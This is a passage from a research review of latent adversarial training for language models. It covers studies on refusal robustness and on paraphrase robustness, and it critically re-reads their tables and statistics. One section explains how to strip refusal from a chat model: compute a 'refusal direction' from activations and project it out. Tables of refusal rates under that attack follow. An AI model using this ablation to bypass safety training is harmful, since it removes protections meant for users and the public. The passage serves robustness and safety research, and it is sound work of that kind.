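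Neither harm nor refusal appears in the 66 statements, so answer forcing and practice on similar requests can't explain the result. This suggests that the perturbations disturb something general about the model's behavior. But Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on versions with the answers shuffled, or reversed so that the model agreed with the bad statements. These models eventually resisted direct harmful requests too, but they scored much lower on ordinary tests. A falling jailbreak rate can therefore come from damage to the model, which only measures of usefulness can distinguish from real robustness.

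### What happens to refusal inside the model

Earlier interpretability work had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, which makes possible a latent attack that requires no search. An attacker can compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Replacing every activation x with x − r(r·x), where r is the direction scaled to length 1, removes the direction and makes the model refuse much less.

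Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined how latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the refusal direction. They compared Llama-2-7b-chat with two versions trained using Casper and colleagues' code, one against embedding attacks and the other against latent attacks at layer 4. For each model, they computed the differences between layer 14 activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then found the directions along which these differences were largest.

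In the original model, the leading direction accounted for 49% of the variation and the next for 5%. After embedding training the figures were similar, at 44% and 5%. After LAT they were 54% and 20%. The paper describes this as a more concentrated representation, because the two directions together account for about 74% of the variation. But most of the increase is in the second direction, so it is equally fair to say that refusal went from one main direction to two.

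They then removed each model's refusal direction, or another model's, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests.

| Model attacked | Own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

In each of the last two columns of the table, every model is attacked with the same direction, and the LAT model refuses most often and looks the most robust. It refuses least often and looks the most vulnerable in the column where each model is attacked with its own direction, because the direction computed from the LAT model is a more effective attack on every model. LAT therefore helps an attacker who can compute a direction from the trained model.

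Several of these differences are small. When each model's own direction is removed, the 95% intervals for LAT (13.7–20.1%) and the original (16.9–23.9%) overlap, and only the embedding model differs clearly from the others. Removing one computed direction is a much weaker attack than searching over δ, so the refusal rates provide little evidence about the worst case.

### Training against latent paraphrases

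The quality of a chat model's answers can drop when a user rewords a question, not only when someone tries a jailbreak. Fu and Barez compared the activations of Llama-2-13b-chat halfway through the network on 100 questions, each with ten paraphrases. The activations for the paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be further from those for the original question, and this distance had a correlation of 0.36 with the drop in answer quality.

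They therefore reversed the usual roles of size and damage. Their inner loop makes δ as long as possible while changing the loss on the right answer by no more than ε:

maximise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to |L(δ) − L(0)| ≤ ε.

A perturbation that barely changes the loss should preserve the question's meaning, as a paraphrase does. The search uses the Lagrangian penalty mentioned earlier instead of projection, and minimises −‖δ‖ + λ(|L(δ) − L(0)| − ε). The algorithm raises λ when the loss has changed by more than ε and lowers it otherwise. The outer loop then trains the weights to answer well under the resulting δ, and mixes in ordinary fine-tuning.

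The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, using the worst-worded version of each question.

| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LAT | Latent paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44% | 2.04% | 1.99% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01% | 1.38% | 1.59% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.04% | 2.50% | 4.01% |

Both methods beat ordinary fine-tuning, but the differences are tiny. On 100 questions, half a percentage point is half a question, and the Llama-2-13B test used only 40 questions. In a separate experiment in the same paper, latent paraphrasing on Llama-3-8B had a worst-case score of 4.98%, two and a half times its score in the main comparison, so variation between runs or settings may be larger than the effect. Simply training Llama-3-8B to give consistent answers to paraphrases produced a score of 3.09%, higher than either latent method in the main comparison.

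The limit on the loss, ε, also had little influence on the size of δ. Fu and Barez tried values of ε from 0.01 to 0.10, and in every case the norm of δ grew steadily throughout the inner loop. The final norm seems to have depended on the number of steps rather than the limit, just as it depended on the steps rather than the radius in some of the PGD settings examined earlier. It is also unclear whether such a δ resembles a paraphrase, because a perturbation can leave the loss on one answer unchanged without corresponding to any sentence. The largest model in any of these training experiments is Llama-2-13B, so they don't show how the methods behave on much larger models.
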